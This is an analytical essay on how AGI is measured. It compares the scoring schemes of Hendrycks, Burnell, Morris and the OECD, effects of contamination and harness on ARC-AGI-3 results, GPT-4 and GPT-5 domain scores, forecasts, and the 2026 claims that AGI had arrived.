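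The answer format also changed which model ranked first. On the text puzzles, GPT-5 scored 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56% when choosing from eight options. When the models had to write the answer themselves, GPT-5 rose to 61% and Claude fell to 39%.

Models sometimes do better with images than with text. On ARC-AGI puzzles, *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) reports an average improvement of 3.2% when models summarised the rule from images. The details of the encoding can have a much larger effect. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) compared nine ways of presenting the opening screens of two games from ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the benchmark. The model earned 3 of 28 points for understanding the scene with the original encoding and 25 with the best one, which was also much shorter. Two opening screens are a small sample, but an effect of this size could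 easily hide a real difference in reasoning.

Grid size causes a related problem. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) notes that larger grids take more text to write out. If a tester replaces every cell with a three-by-three block of the same colour, a person sees much the same picture and the rule is no harder, but the text now has nine times as many cells. If a model did worse on the enlarged puzzle, the cause could be trouble with long inputs rather than with induction.

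### Questions the system has already seen

Psychologists keep test questions secret because a person who has seen the answers is no longer showing the ability. AI developers train their models on vast amounts of published text, which may include the questions, the answers and discussions of both, a problem known as contamination. Hendrycks and colleagues say that companies sometimes make it worse by training on data that are very similar or identical to the tests. Companies have a clear incentive to raise their scores, since they publish them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published ARC-AGI results in 2025.

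Using private questions, as in the two private Raven sets, is the most direct way to protect against contamination, but it makes the test less open. Although Hendrycks and colleagues say that anyone can assess whether an AI can do their tasks, an outsider cannot repeat the induction test with the same puzzles.

Researchers can also look for signs that a model copied its answers. When *PotARCin* excluded answers that exactly matched items in an existing collection, accuracy on constrained generation, one of its five dimensions, fell by 3.4–7.6 points. The drop is noticeable but too small to account for the models' success, and some of the matches may have been coincidental.

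New questions do not remove every advantage a model gets from its training data. The Wisconsin test depends partly on people not knowing that the rule will change. A model trained on descriptions of the test can probably predict the change, even if the cards are new. Rephrasing the instructions would not help much if the model still recognised the procedure. A game with different materials and a different kind of hidden change might be a better check, and ARC-AGI-3 is closer to this.

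### Tools, memory and the harness

Burnell and colleagues point out that if a system can search the internet, asking it about historical events tests its ability to search rather than its memory for facts. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore disable external tools for tests of common sense, arithmetic, hallucinations and long-term memory storage. But they allow search for questions about current affairs. This is reasonable for a system whose training ended months ago, but it means that the system can earn one of the 100 points by looking things up.

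Some aids are less obvious than a search engine. Haznitrama and colleagues give models a record of all previous moves in the box game, which people normally have to remember. When people received the record too, their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98. Several models scored near zero on the hard image version even with the full record. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember the state of the game, while models struggle to use the information they already have. If so, the human and machine versions of the test are hard for different reasons, which raises the question of whether the test has measurement invariance, meaning that it measures the same thing in both groups.

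The software that supplies such records and tools is the harness, and ARC-AGI-3 shows how much it can change a score. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then win in few moves. Hendrycks and colleagues relate it to their adaptation task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model under two harnesses, at six settings for how much the model reasons:

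| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue. The scores do not show how much each feature contributes, because the harness adds both at once. At equal effort, the gap is 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 at the high setting. People often compare the best results, 62.7% and 99.9%, which come from different effort settings.

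OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem in tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it needed about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found a large effect with Astra as well.

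Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, criticises the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because Astra's figure came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the standard one. The criticism is correct, but the title goes too far. Under the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, so the newer model is much better at these games. Sol also scored only 38.3% with the features that took Astra close to 100%, though on a different set of games.

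ARC Prize now reports both results because they measure different things. The standard harness compares all models under one interface, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter harness shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it.

The Provider Adapter result is probably the better one to compare with human results, because human players do not lose their train of thought after every move. Whether compaction amounts to long-term memory is a separate dispute. A third harness, PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run its own code, which it used to build maze solvers and other software for particular games. ARC Prize's human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so the PRO-LONG result is for Astra together with its tools and has no matching human figure.

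### Testing the model or the whole system

Burnell and colleagues think evaluators should test the whole system, including any built-in tools or modules. Developers often do not disclose how their systems work, and the parts may be hard to separate. Even if a tester could isolate the model, its results would not represent the product people use. Burnell and colleagues add that the human brain is modular too, with interconnected systems that have different functions.

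They recognise that it is awkward to say intelligence belongs to the system, because the same model then becomes more intelligent in a better harness. This is like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They leave the choice of tools to be settled for each test, but insist that people in the comparison group have at least the same tools as the AI.

Giving the person and the machine the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't make the test more specific. If both can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz doesn't test memory. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems and also to isolate abilities, and these aims conflict somewhat. A sensible compromise would be to leave on whatever the system needs to function normally, such as retained reasoning, and switch off whatever would do the tested job for it. ARC-AGI-3 suggests that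 removing too much can be as misleading as allowing too much. It will sometimes be hard to decide what to switch off, but a tester can always report both results with the settings that produced them.

### Requirements for new tests, and a competition to build them

Burnell and colleagues set five requirements for the tasks in a test battery. Each task should target a specific ability, so that a failure points to a particular weakness. The questions should stay private. An independent third party should audit the tasks and the results. The tasks should range from easy to hard for people, partly because some tasks that are easy for people are hard for AI systems. They should also vary in structure and format (multiple choice and open answers, text and images, single questions and longer exchanges), because the quirks of one format can raise or lower a score.

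The AGI definition only partly meets these requirements. Its induction task uses private questions in two formats, but the people who designed the score also hold them. The adaptation point can depend on a single, well-known test. Other existing benchmarks have similar faults, and Burnell and colleagues say that many of the good ones are fully public.

To get new tests, Google DeepMind opened a competition in March 2026 on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. Burnell and colleagues gave it five tracks, one for each faculty, such as attention or metacognition, where they saw the largest gaps in evaluation. Entrants could build their tests on Kaggle's platform and try them on a range of leading models. Half of the $200,000 prize fund was for the top two entries in each track, at $10,000 each. The other half was for four grand prizes of $25,000, according to Enterprise DNA. Entries closed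 on 16 April, with results due on 1 June.

*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an account by one entrant, describes an "Optimizer Benchmark" for the executive functions track. The entrant thought the competition was meant to separate recall from reasoning, since it is hard to tell whether a model that solves a problem on an ordinary benchmark has worked out something new or matched a pattern from its training data.

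In November 2026, Google DeepMind launched another benchmark on Kaggle, Humanity's First Exam, to measure reliability. Kelly (2026), in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, announced its 544 prompts. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that it tests whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time, and that a three-week contest offers $50,000 to people who find tasks that the leading models still fail. Most human tests assume that a person who can do an easy task once will be able to do it again, which is a riskier assumption for AI systems. In the easy image version of the box game, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so a tester who ran it once could have reported almost anything from failure to near-competence.

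## How test results become ratings

An AI system's raw result on a test might be 80 correct answers out of 100. The AI schemes turn results like this into ratings in three ways. Hendrycks and colleagues give points for the tasks a system can do. Burnell and colleagues calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms. The OECD's experts describe five levels and choose the one that best fits current AI.

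### Points for tasks solved

Each part of the ten domains in the AGI definition is worth between one and six points. Hendrycks and colleagues decide separately for each part what earns partial credit:

| Part | Points | How a system earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 2 | All or nothing |
| Science, social science, history | 2 each | 1 for one school subject, 2 for two or more |
| Each branch of mathematics | 2 | 1 for rudimentary ability, 2 for proficiency |
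| Induction | 4 | For each of two versions, 1 from the 50th percentile and 2 from the 90th |
| Retrieval fluency | 6 | 1 for each type of fluency in which it equals a typical well-educated adult |
| Avoiding hallucinations | 4 | Must hallucinate on less than 5% of a set of short factual questions; no intermediate step |
| Visual perception | 4 | 2 for one of five skills, 4 for all five |
| Speech recognition | 4 | 2 for matching people on clean recordings, 4 for noisy ones too |

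These steps hide some differences between systems and exaggerate others. A system whose only visual skill is captioning photographs gets two points for perception, the same as one that has mastered four of the five skills. On the Raven puzzles, a system's points stay the same from the 50th to the 89th percentile, then double at the 90th. A system that knows physics and chemistry but no biology gets full marks for science. Hendrycks and colleagues defend this last rule by saying they want evidence of appreciable knowledge, not knowledge of every subject.

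The pass marks are set in different ways. For deduction, theory of mind and speech recognition, Hendrycks and colleagues use figures that they label "human-level", such as 87.5% on one theory-of-mind dataset and 85.4% on another. For school subjects, they require the top mark in an Advanced Placement exam, which often puts a pupil at about the 80th percentile or higher among those who take it. For visual reasoning, they require more than 80% on each of five datasets, but they do not tie that figure to any human result.

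Many other tasks have no pass mark, so the grader must use discretion. To award the two points for natural speech, for example, someone listens to the system say a few sentences and decides whether it sounds robotic. Scores can differ because anyone may grade a system. Hendrycks and colleagues leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement was reasonable. They do not report how closely graders agree or give a margin of error for the total.

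Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that anyone assessing a definition of AGI should also ask who certifies the result and who may revise the standard. Letting everyone grade avoids giving that power to one company, but it also means no score is official. Aguilera Briones alone assigned the scores the paper uses to compare several definitions of AGI, and concedes that independent raters still need to test them.

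### A position among people

Burnell and colleagues would replace most of this discretion with a measurement. They propose giving the AI system's tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. The adults would get the same instructions, answer format, tools and worked examples (if any) as the system. For each faculty, the evaluator would then calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the proposal with hypothetical systems.

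To find that percentage, the evaluator needs one score per faculty for every person and system. The simplest method is to average the results of all the tasks in the faculty, but an average depends heavily on the mix of questions. If one system answers 60% of an easy set correctly and another answers 60% of a hard set, their averages are equal, although the second is probably more capable.

Item response theory estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker on a single scale. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)). Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance is 73% if the person's ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and 27% if it is one unit lower. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the right and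 wrong answers. The evaluator can then compare test-takers who answered different sets of questions, if the sets overlap enough to link them.

Burnell and colleagues think this method could give more robust and informative results than simple aggregation. But the simple version of the method assumes that questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone, and some tasks that are easy for people are hard for AI. A system that solves the hardest puzzles and fails the easiest would get a middling ability estimate that describes it badly.

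*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) uses a related model but sets the difficulties by rubric. It gives each question a demand level from 0 to 5 for every ability. Most adults would meet a level 1 demand, and only a small minority would meet a level 5 demand. The difficulty at level d is e^(λd), so each extra level multiplies it by the same amount; if λ were 0.7, difficulty would roughly double with each level. The model then compares a system's capability with the difficulty as a ratio. This avoids having to test a human sample, but the link to people depends on the researchers' intuition about how many adults could meet each demand. A level 4 demand on working memory also may not be as hard as a level 4 demand on theory of mind.

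However the evaluator calculates the faculty score, Burnell and colleagues want it to come with an estimate of its uncertainty. They name three main sources:

- **Task quality.** Badly worded prompts or a narrow range of tasks make the results less informative.
- **Construct validity.** A test of attention may partly measure something else, or the system may have seen the questions before.
- **Randomness.** A generative system can give very different answers when it repeats the same task, especially a task with many steps.

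Running the test again reduces only the uncertainty from randomness. If a test meant to measure attention actually measures a different ability, repeating it a thousand times only gives a more precise estimate of that other ability. The human sample also adds error, though usually less. With a sample of 200 people, a system's placement at the 31st percentile has a standard error of about three percentile points from this source.

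Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system whose profile falls below the human median in any faculty is likely to struggle in at least some real situations, while one above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many. They say a system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. They considered requiring a system to equal the best person in the sample, but it is hard to put a margin of error on a maximum because it depends on one person and tends to rise as the sample grows.

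Being above the median in every faculty is a strict standard, because a person above the median in one faculty is often below it in another. If ten normally distributed abilities all correlated with each other at 0.5, only one person in 11 would be above the median in all of them.

Google DeepMind had already used percentiles in an earlier scheme, which shares several authors with the newer one. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, define five levels of performance:

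| Level | Minimum performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than all people |

A general system is rated at a given level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues decline to specify the exact share, though they expect it to be very high but probably below 100%.

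The word "skilled" makes a large difference to the rating. Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English writing only with the writing of adults literate and fluent in English, whereas Burnell and colleagues would use the same sample of adults for every faculty. Suppose only a fifth of adults can do calculus at all. The median of that fifth is at the 90th percentile of all adults, so a system could outperform 85% of adults at calculus and still fall short of "Competent".

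### Placement on described levels

The OECD criticises the top of this scale, "outperforms 100% of humans", as abstract and hard to measure in practice. Its own ratings rely on written descriptions and expert judgement. The OECD says a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped develop the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. Ideally, each scale would have formal tests that both people and AI systems had taken. Many such tests do not exist, so the experts also consider competitions and analyses of individual systems, and use their own judgement where evidence is lacking.

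The OECD requires AI to "consistently and reliably possess most aspects" of a level's description to reach that level. In its language example, large language models in November 2024 had many of the level 3 abilities, but they reasoned poorly, hallucinated and could not keep learning. The experts placed them on the threshold between levels 2 and 3, and the published rating is 3 because the models met most of the other criteria. Elsewhere in the same publication, however, the OECD says that AI at a given level can simulate all aspects of the capability up to that level, which would probably make the language rating 2.

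Each rating describes the best AI in its domain, and the best system may differ between domains. Creativity is at level 3 because of AlphaZero, a program that found surprising strategies in board games, while language models are typically at level 2. Because the nine ratings don't describe a single system, an evaluator cannot compare them directly with a set of percentiles for GPT-5.

The levels are also not equal steps towards human ability. The experts put developments that AI had already achieved at the lower levels and those still to come at the upper ones. The OECD says this indirectly explains why every current rating is 2 or 3. The scales also treat the same fault differently. AI overcomes hallucination only at level 5 of the scale for knowledge, learning and memory, but critical evaluation of knowledge appears at level 3 of the metacognition scale. The OECD accepts that it may need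 to harmonise the scales.

An earlier exercise shows how much experts can disagree. In 2021, for the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?*, computer scientists judged whether AI could answer questions from an international survey of adults' literacy and numeracy. The OECD reports that, on average, 78% of experts shared the majority view on a literacy question and 62% on a numeracy question. Eleven people flipping coins would also produce an average majority of about 62%, so the numeracy figure is weak evidence of consensus. Two firmly opposed camps would give the same figure, so it doesn't show that the experts were guessing.

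The disagreement was also greater on the harder questions. The OECD found that few of the 11 computer scientists who rated the literacy questions thought AI would fail the easy ones, but they split roughly in half on a larger share of the harder ones. A rating on a five-level scale depends mostly on cases like these, near the limit of what AI can do.

Experts in a study of American jobs reached similar levels of agreement. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated how far current AI could automate various work tasks, with at least two experts per task. Their agreement was 0.54 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is below the 0.8 that researchers often look for, even though the study used extra reviews to keep the ratings for each task close together.

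Judgement-based ratings also go out of date unless the experts meet again. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026 and a monthly survey of experts. Its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* lists keeping the indicators up to date as a priority for 2026. A doubtful placement can affect the OECD's estimates of how exposed many jobs are to AI.

### One result under all three rules

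Suppose that a system answers 80 of 100 reasoning questions correctly, and that the median person answers 85.

Suppose the points rule makes the ability worth two points, with a pass mark of 85 and no partial credit. The system scores below 85, so it gets no points. If the pass mark were 80, it would get both.

The percentile depends on how much people's scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 questions, the system is half a standard deviation below the median, at the 31st percentile. With a standard deviation of 5 it would be at the 16th, and with 20 at the 40th. If the sample consists of skilled adults, all three percentiles are below "Competent" on the scale used by Morris and colleagues.

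The OECD's rule requires looking at the answers by level. Suppose 40 questions match the description of level 2, 40 match level 3 and 20 match level 4, and the system gets 39, 34 and 7 right. An expert who considers 34 out of 40 reliable would choose level 3, and a stricter one would choose level 2.

Now suppose that a new version gets six more of the level 4 questions right, for a total of 86:

| Rule | 80 correct | 86 correct |
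|---|---|---|
| Points, with a pass mark of 85 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Percentile, with a standard deviation of 10 | 31st | 54th |
| Band in Levels of AGI | Emerging | Competent |
| Described level | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |

The same improvement can earn full marks, a moderate rise or no change, and it might also be luck. If the 100 questions are a random selection from a larger pool, the 95% margin of error around 80 correct answers is about 8 either way, which corresponds to a range from the 10th to the 61st percentile. With 1,000 questions, the range would narrow to between the 23rd and the 40th. An evaluator can report such a range alongside a percentile, whereas a score of 0 or 2 points doesn't show that the result was close.

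### Who the system is compared with

Aguilera Briones notes that a phrase like "better than the average human" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort each side has. The choice of humans alone can reverse the verdict. Suppose the median of 85 in the example above is for adults with an upper secondary education, and the median is 78 for all adults and 90 for university graduates, with the same spread in each group. The system's 80 correct answers would then put it at the 58th percentile of all adults, the 31st of adults with an upper secondary education, and the 16th of university graduates.

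Burnell and colleagues chose the middle group because real-world tasks require knowledge and abilities that usually develop fully only in adulthood and with formal education. This seems a reasonable compromise, as long as readers don't take "below the human median" to mean "worse than most people". The OECD is less consistent. Some of its scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, which it lists as a limitation.

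The AGI definition names only the well-educated adult as its point of comparison, but its pass marks imply several different standards. A system has to match the typical well-educated adult in fluency and the average one in speed, but it has to reach the 90th percentile for full marks in induction. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a person with a full score as a "highly proficient" individual, which is another standard again.

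Real people would probably score well below 100%. Fluency, speed and induction together carry 20 points. Someone exactly average at all three would get 18, losing two for induction, but few people are average at everything. On each of the ten speed tests, about half of well-educated adults fall below the average and get no point, so they would average about 5 out of 10, and for the same reason about 3 out of 6 for fluency. Assuming that the population for the Raven puzzles is also well-educated adults, roughly half would get nothing on each version, 40% one point and 10% two. That averages 0.6 per version, or 1.2 out of 4 for both. The total is about 9 of the 20 points.

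Well-educated adults would surely do better on other parts, such as common sense and remembering a story for two days. But Hendrycks and colleagues did not test a human sample, so nobody knows what these adults would score in total. If they typically scored 75%, a system that scored 80% would already be ahead of most of them on this measure, although its score would suggest it still had a fifth of the way to go.

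## What the published scores show

Hendrycks and colleagues have published scores for only two systems, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). The table gives each system's score out of ten in each domain.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
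| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **30** |

An early version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%. The current version still has that figure in its discussion section, but its abstract reports 57%, which is the sum of the ten domain scores. It is unclear which part lost the point. The change hardly matters, because a single speed test is worth one point and two reasonable graders could easily differ by more than that.

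### Where the 30 points came from

Twelve of the 30 points come from images and sound. Hendrycks and colleagues treat GPT-4 as a text-only system, so it scores zero for both vision and hearing. GPT-5 accepts images and speech, which earned it four points for visual processing, six for auditory processing and two for the parts of working memory that involve images. Speech recognition alone accounts for four points, as many as GPT-4 scored in all of mathematics.

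Another 13 points come from mathematics and reasoning. In mathematics, GPT-4 had full marks for arithmetic, one point each for algebra and probability, and nothing for geometry or calculus, whereas GPT-5 has full marks for all five. GPT-4 got no points for on-the-spot reasoning, while GPT-5 has full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, and half marks for induction. GPT-4's zero means that it did not reach the first step at which the scheme awards a point. It may still have been able to draw some correct conclusions from two premises, so the gain of seven points probably exaggerates how much reasoning improved.

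Of the last five points, one is for culture and four are for reading and writing. Hendrycks and colleagues trace GPT-4's losses in reading and writing to three limits. It had trouble with the letters inside words, because language models process text in chunks called tokens. Its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, was too small for long documents. Its working memory was too imprecise for careful proofreading. GPT-5 overcame all three. Its larger context window raised its score for reading but not for textual working memory, where both systems have the maximum of two points.

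Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, name image support, audio support, the larger context window and mathematical skill as GPT-5's main improvements. They omit on-the-spot reasoning, even though it gained more points than any other domain and they say elsewhere that it has made substantial progress. Khoja co-authored the AGI definition, and Dan Hendrycks, the definition's lead author, contributed to the article.

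### What GPT-5 still lacked

GPT-5 missed 43 points. The table separates the parts where it got nothing from those where it got partial credit.

| Domain | No points (points available) | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | – | Culture, 1 of 2 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Adaptation (1) | Induction, 2 of 4 |
| Working memory | Sound (2) | Vision, 1 of 4; cross-modal, 1 of 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associative (4), meaningful (3), verbatim (3) | – |
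| Long-term memory retrieval | Avoiding hallucinations (4) | Fluency, 4 of 6 |
| Visual processing | Reasoning (2), spatial scanning (1) | Perception, 2 of 4; generation, 2 of 3 |
| Auditory processing | Phonetic coding (1), rhythm (1), music (1) | Voice, 2 of 3 |
| Speed | Seven of the ten tests (7) | – |

GPT-4 also scored zero on everything in the middle column. Those parts are worth 30 points together, so neither system earned any points on nearly a third of the scale.

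GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score three points for speed, all of them for reading, writing and simple arithmetic. Hendrycks and colleagues say that GPT-4 could not do the tests that use images or sound, and that GPT-5 could handle such material but only slowly. Both systems get zero for these tests because the scheme gives no points for doing a task too slowly.

### A diagnosis of the gaps

Khoja and Hiscott ask what kind of advance would close the gap in each domain where GPT-5 lost many points. They distinguish business-as-usual engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, and a paradigm shift on the scale of the pretrained Transformer, the design behind today's language models. They expect business-as-usual engineering to be enough for every gap except long-term memory storage, which they think needs a standard breakthrough.

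The evidence for steady progress is strongest in visual reasoning. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* introduced the SPACE benchmark, which draws on decades of cognitive science research. It covers navigating large environments, reasoning about the shapes and layouts of objects, and spatial attention and memory. On a subset of SPACE, Khoja and Hiscott report scores of 43.8% for GPT-4o (May 2024) and 70.8% for GPT-5 (August 2025), against a human average of 88.9%. OpenAI's models therefore closed about 60% of the gap to the human average in 15 months. The GPT-5 figure comes from internal tests at the Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works.

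Progress on MindCube was slower. In this test, a model sees a scene from a few viewpoints and must work out where things are and how the scene would look after a movement. Khoja and Hiscott use it to measure spatial navigation memory, a part of visual working memory. GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%. According to the research group Epoch AI, people score about 95% on a diagnostic subset of the questions, so GPT-5 closed just over a third of the gap between GPT-4o and people.

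IntPhys 2, a benchmark from Meta, shows a model videos and asks whether the events in them are physically plausible. The best models did only slightly better than chance, so there was hardly any progress to extrapolate. Khoja and Hiscott would not be surprised if ordinary engineering brought large improvements, since general progress tends to raise many abilities at once. They acknowledge that others, such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, think this ability may require more fundamental advances. LeCun's view deserves some weight, because a score near chance gives little reason to think existing methods are working. The result also matters more than it might seem to, because spotting implausible videos is one of the five skills a system needs for full marks in visual perception.

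Khoja and Hiscott attribute most of the models' shortfall in reasoning to perception. On a Raven-style test, the leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a written description instead of the original image, and with the description they outperformed most people. If only the format differs, the models could presumably already do the reasoning. But writing the description does part of the solver's work, so some of the gain may reflect an easier reasoning problem.

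For hallucinations, Khoja and Hiscott rely on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of very specific factual questions. The model answers without the internet and should decline rather than give a wrong answer. GPT-5 gave invented answers to more than 30% of the questions. Anthropic's Claude models did so far less often, though still more often than people, which Khoja and Hiscott take as a sign that known methods can solve the problem. The points rule gives no credit for rates above 5%, so a company that reduced the rate from 30% to 6% would still get zero out of four. Taken literally, the rule would also give full marks to a model that declined every question, although that model would lose points for general knowledge.

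Their case on hearing is more indirect. They think the large companies have given sound a low priority, and point out that a startup, Sesame AI, had produced voice models well ahead of those from the leading laboratories. This is good evidence about the quality of a synthetic voice, where GPT-5 lost one point, but weaker evidence about rhythm, music and the sounds within words, where it lost the other three.

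### Khoja's forecast

Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. These figures imply that if no company has released such a model by the end of 2028, the chance of a release in the following two years is 60%.

A simple extrapolation gives a similar date. The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5, or about one point a month. At that rate, another 39 points would take until late 2028. But two scores cannot establish a trend, and 12 of the 30 points came from adding pictures and sound to a text-only system, which a developer can do only once.

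The forecast probably depends mainly on memory storage. To score above 95%, even a system with full marks in the other nine domains would need more than five of the ten points for storage. This is the only domain where Khoja and Hiscott expect to need a breakthrough, and the date of a breakthrough is much harder to predict than that of the next improvement on SPACE.

Hendrycks and colleagues were also cautious about the near term. In October 2025, they considered a score of 100% unlikely within a year.

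### The low entries in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a domain-by-domain AGI score for a model later than GPT-5. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* announced a dashboard that uses the definition to track the industry's overall progress towards AGI and ranks individual models on other benchmarks. Like the OECD's ratings, the industry-wide figure does not profile any single system.

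Results on other tests give some idea of which entries have probably changed. They do not justify a new total, because these tests differ from the ones in the definition and the same pass marks may not apply.

**Induction** (2 of 4) has almost certainly improved. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 85.0 on ARC-AGI-2, the second series of coloured-grid puzzles, in April 2026. But the two missing points probably depend on Raven puzzles shown as pictures, and a model can solve a grid puzzle as text without being good at reading pictures.

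**Adaptation** (0 of 1) has probably improved too. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. A system that works out the rules of new games in so few actions should be able to notice when a card-sorting rule changes, so Astra would very likely earn this point.

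**Hallucinations** (0 of 4) are a more doubtful case. GPT-5.5 led several general rankings in spring 2026 but still tended to give wrong answers confidently. A model can get much better at research mathematics and still invent the date of an obscure battle, so progress elsewhere is weak evidence that any model now stays below the 5% limit.

**Vision** (4 of 10) has the most evidence, but it is mixed. Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs* reports 93.8% for GPT-5.5 and 88.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a set of 80 questions, a difference of four questions. Nine of the 16 models made no mistakes on questions about relations and topology, such as which things are connected or inside one another, so that part of the test is too easy to separate strong models.

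Models appear to do much worse on tests that require building a mental picture of a scene or an object. In July 2026, Epoch AI still described leading models as far below people on MindCube and on SpatialViz-Bench, a test of spatial visualisation on which people average about 82%. Both descriptions depend on results that the benchmarks' creators collect, so they may not reflect the newest models. In *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (March 2026), Tan, Gu and colleagues also found that models fell short of people in reasoning about physical interactions, a weakness close to the one IntPhys 2 had exposed. Models have probably improved on spatial questions that state the relations clearly, but a grader should be slow to award the missing points for perception and navigation.

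The **hearing** score (6 of 10) is harder to update. Voice quality may well have improved since October 2025, but the assessment from that month is still the best guide to rhythm, musical judgement and phonetic coding.

**Speed** (3 of 10) may have risen. Last Week in AI, a news digest, relays reports that Astra booked appointments, searched job listings and looked for apartments faster than an average person. These long tasks involve a lot of text, so a system could finish first because it reads quickly and still be slow to react to a sound or move a pointer. GPT-5 already has the point for reading speed. The definition tests these abilities separately, with tasks such as drawing as many circles as possible in 20 seconds.

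Some of the most impressive progress since GPT-5 would not change the score. According to the AGI Society, Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. But GPT-5 already had ten out of ten for mathematics, which the scheme tests only up to roughly the level of a first calculus course.

### The claims that AGI had arrived

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch, its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" and told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, without saying which definition he meant. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report of the same briefing in which Brockman described AGI as a "mission concept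 or spiritual concept". Brockman said the term no longer had the contractual meaning it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft.

Three days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. He credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Both men had an obvious commercial interest in the claim. The claim could still be true, but their interest in it is a reason to want a test that someone else has chosen.

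Gary Marcus, a co-author of the AGI definition and a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). Marcus pointed to ten varied tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed, rather than to the definition he had helped write. They regard success on at least eight of the tasks as strong evidence of generality.

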